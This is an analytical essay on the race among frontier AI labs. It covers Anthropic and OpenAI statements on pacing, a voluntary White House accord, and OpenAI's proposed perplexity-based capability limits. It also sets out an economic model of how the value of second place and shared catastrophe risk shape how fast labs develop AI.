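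In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also argued that Anthropic could improve safety across the industry by setting an example, since other labs copy practices that attract good job candidates. In a footnote, he added that a company can set such an example to some extent even if it isn't leading. Amodei therefore doesn't seem to think second place is worthless, at least in terms of influence.

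Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was less impressed. He pointed out that by racing towards superintelligence itself, Anthropic encourages other labs to do the same, and that if a company can set a good example from second place, it has less need to be first. He accepted that Anthropic sometimes gives up money to do the right thing, but said it doesn't always.

### The accord and the proposed limits

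Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

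Even a lab that thinks second place is worthless can keep these promises, because an audit costs very little compared with training a model and the accord doesn't limit how fast a lab can improve its models. The accord could even help the leading companies if customers preferred to buy from signatories.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal that would affect the race itself. *People must remain in control of the future* suggested that labs agree on limits to how capable their models may become relative to people. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits would change as safeguards improved. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common rules. The offer was conditional, because OpenAI was asking for rules that would let it be careful without falling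 behind.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the agreement could forbid labs from going below a certain perplexity without stronger safeguards.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it much better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would push labs to do more reinforcement learning.

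The published figures gave OpenAI some information about how advanced Anthropic's models were, which a lab in a desperate race might prefer to hide. But both companies would gain from a limit that applied to them equally, as in the lottery contest. Even ordinary companies would like to agree to spend less on competing, which is one reason competition law usually forbids such agreements. In September, Amodei had suggested that the US government might issue waivers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

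### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to success and to help it instead, which is a much bigger commitment than a pause. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The charter containing the promise was still on OpenAI's website after the company's restructuring in October 2025, but it is much less clear that OpenAI would keep the promise. Anthropic was arguably the obvious candidate in late 2026, since it presents itself as the careful lab and Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei about pacing. OpenAI responded to falling behind Anthropic in revenue by releasing better models and raising another $15 billion. It could argue that Anthropic was not careful enough, or that Anthropic had less than an even chance of success within two years.

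Keeping the promise would also be more expensive now. When OpenAI wrote the charter, it was a nonprofit with no shareholders. By November 2026, investors valued it at $1.25 trillion. Helping Anthropic win would wipe out almost all of that if second place were nearly worthless, but would leave shareholders with a large business if second place were worth 40% of first. If OpenAI invoked the clause, it would therefore be very strong evidence that the company either thought second place was worth having or feared a catastrophe more than losing.

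### A model of prizes and shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three labs that compete for a prize but share the danger of a catastrophe. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for research that makes its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. The race begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs use half their compute for research, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

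Slowing down gives the labs more time to learn how to make AI safe. It also leaves them using dangerous models for longer, but in the main version of the model the extra learning matters more. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and the winner also gets a prize worth Π. The winner therefore ends up with Π + B and the others with B, so

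s = B/(Π + B)

Gan sets the prize at three times B, so s is 0.25. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win, but not certain to. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5.

Suppose one of three evenly matched labs considers delaying by a month. The delay would reduce its one-in-three chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3B, so the lab's expected payoff of 2B would fall by 0.05B, or 2.5%. Receiving the payoff a month later would reduce its value by another 0.25%. The lab should therefore wait only if its delay makes everyone's survival at least 2.75% more likely. Because its research creates only a third of the danger, this threshold is equivalent to a delay by all three labs making survival about 8.3% more likely.

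If a rule delayed all three labs together, none would lose its chance of the prize. They would only have to wait longer for it, so a month's delay would be worthwhile if it made survival just 0.25% more likely. The difference between 8.3% and 0.25% explains why the model's labs race even though they would all do better by slowing down together.

Gan's calculations also show how the race changes with the size of the prize relative to B, and therefore with s:

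| Runner-up share (s) | Compute spent on research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |

The size of V alone makes no difference here. If the prize and the value of every lab's business both double, each lab has twice as much to gain from winning and twice as much to lose in a catastrophe, so it makes the same choice. But in the lottery contest, a larger V led to more spending at any value of s, because companies paid for research with money whose value didn't depend on the outcome. Labs that think they are risking their survival should pay more attention to s than labs that think they are only risking money.

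In Gan's model, adding a lab makes the race faster. The race takes 27.7 months with two labs and 14.6 months with four, and the risk rises from 53% to 81%. Each lab in a larger group creates a smaller share of the danger, so it gains less safety by slowing down. It also has one more rival to beat to the prize. These results assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

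Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three nearly stops its research, the others reduce theirs from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three nearly stop, it falls to 6%. A rule that delayed the end of the race by no more than a year would reduce the risk to 47%.

Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab with just as much to gain from speed. Audits might still lead labs to work harder on safety. If every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to about 54%. But the labs would also raise the share used for research from 50% to 75%, the most then available, which would waste some of the benefit. The model doesn't measure how well audits catch dangerous behaviour, so this isn't a full assessment of the accord.

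Gan assumes that labs spend half their compute on research and calculates how important a head start must be to explain it, so the model can't show that real labs are racing for a prize. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is 25%, competition for the prize explains, on average, less than half of the gap between racing and a common rule, and the labs' indifference to the danger they create for others explains the rest. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, which gives real labs a reason to spend less on research.

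### Fear of a shared catastrophe

A lab might slow down even if second place is worthless, because a catastrophe would make winning worthless too. Suppose two evenly matched labs are racing for $1,000 billion, second place is worth nothing (s = 0), and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. Each lab's expected payoff is $300 billion. If one lab can reduce the risk to 30% by working more carefully, and this lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 45%, its expected payoff rises to $315 billion, so it should slow down out of self-interest, even without an agreement.

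Anthropic's six-week delay can be judged in the same way. By Gan's estimate of the value of a head start, finishing six weeks later would reduce the chances of one of three evenly matched labs from 33.3% to about 31.1%. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. If we treat that as the risk before the delay, the table shows how low the delay would have to bring it to be worthwhile:

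| How bad the catastrophe is for the lab's leaders | s = 0 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab loses its profits | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| They also count a loss ten times the value of first place | 24.8% | 24.9% |

A leader who cares only about profit would accept a six-week delay only if they believed it could reduce the risk by more than five percentage points at s = 0, or by almost two at s = 0.4. Reductions that large are hard to believe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than losing a company's profits needs a reduction of only about a fifth of a point at s = 0, or a tenth of a point at s = 0.4. So if Amodei means what he says about the danger, we can learn almost nothing from the delay about what he thinks second place is worth.

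The same fear can make a lab go faster. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. If a lab's leaders believe that they can build AI with a 10% risk of catastrophe and that their closest rival would take a 40% risk, they will think that handing that rival the lead makes everyone less safe. Amodei made a similar argument when he announced the delay, saying that AI companies had to slow down but that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.
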